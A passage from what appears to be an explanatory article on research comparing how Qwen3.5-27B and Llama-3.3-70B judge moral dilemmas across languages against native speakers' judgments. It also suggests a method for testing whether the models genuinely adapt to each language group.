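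Psychologists have found that bilingual people's moral judgments can similarly shift when they use a foreign language. The shift comes from using the language and doesn't require them to adopt the values of its native speakers.

Deontology is prominent in Qwen3.5-27B's Hindi explanations, and the researchers relate this to an emphasis on duty in South Asia. This is the best evidence for local adaptation, but the model scored 0.34 on the native Hindi dilemmas, so its deontological explanations didn't bring its verdicts close to those of Hindi speakers.

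Llama-3.3-70B matched native speakers' judgments about equally well in all six languages. The model may have adapted to each group, or the groups may have agreed on most dilemmas. To find out which, researchers would need to identify the dilemmas on which the majority of Hindi speakers disagrees with the majority of English speakers, then check whether the model's verdict changes with the language on those dilemmas and stays the same on the rest.
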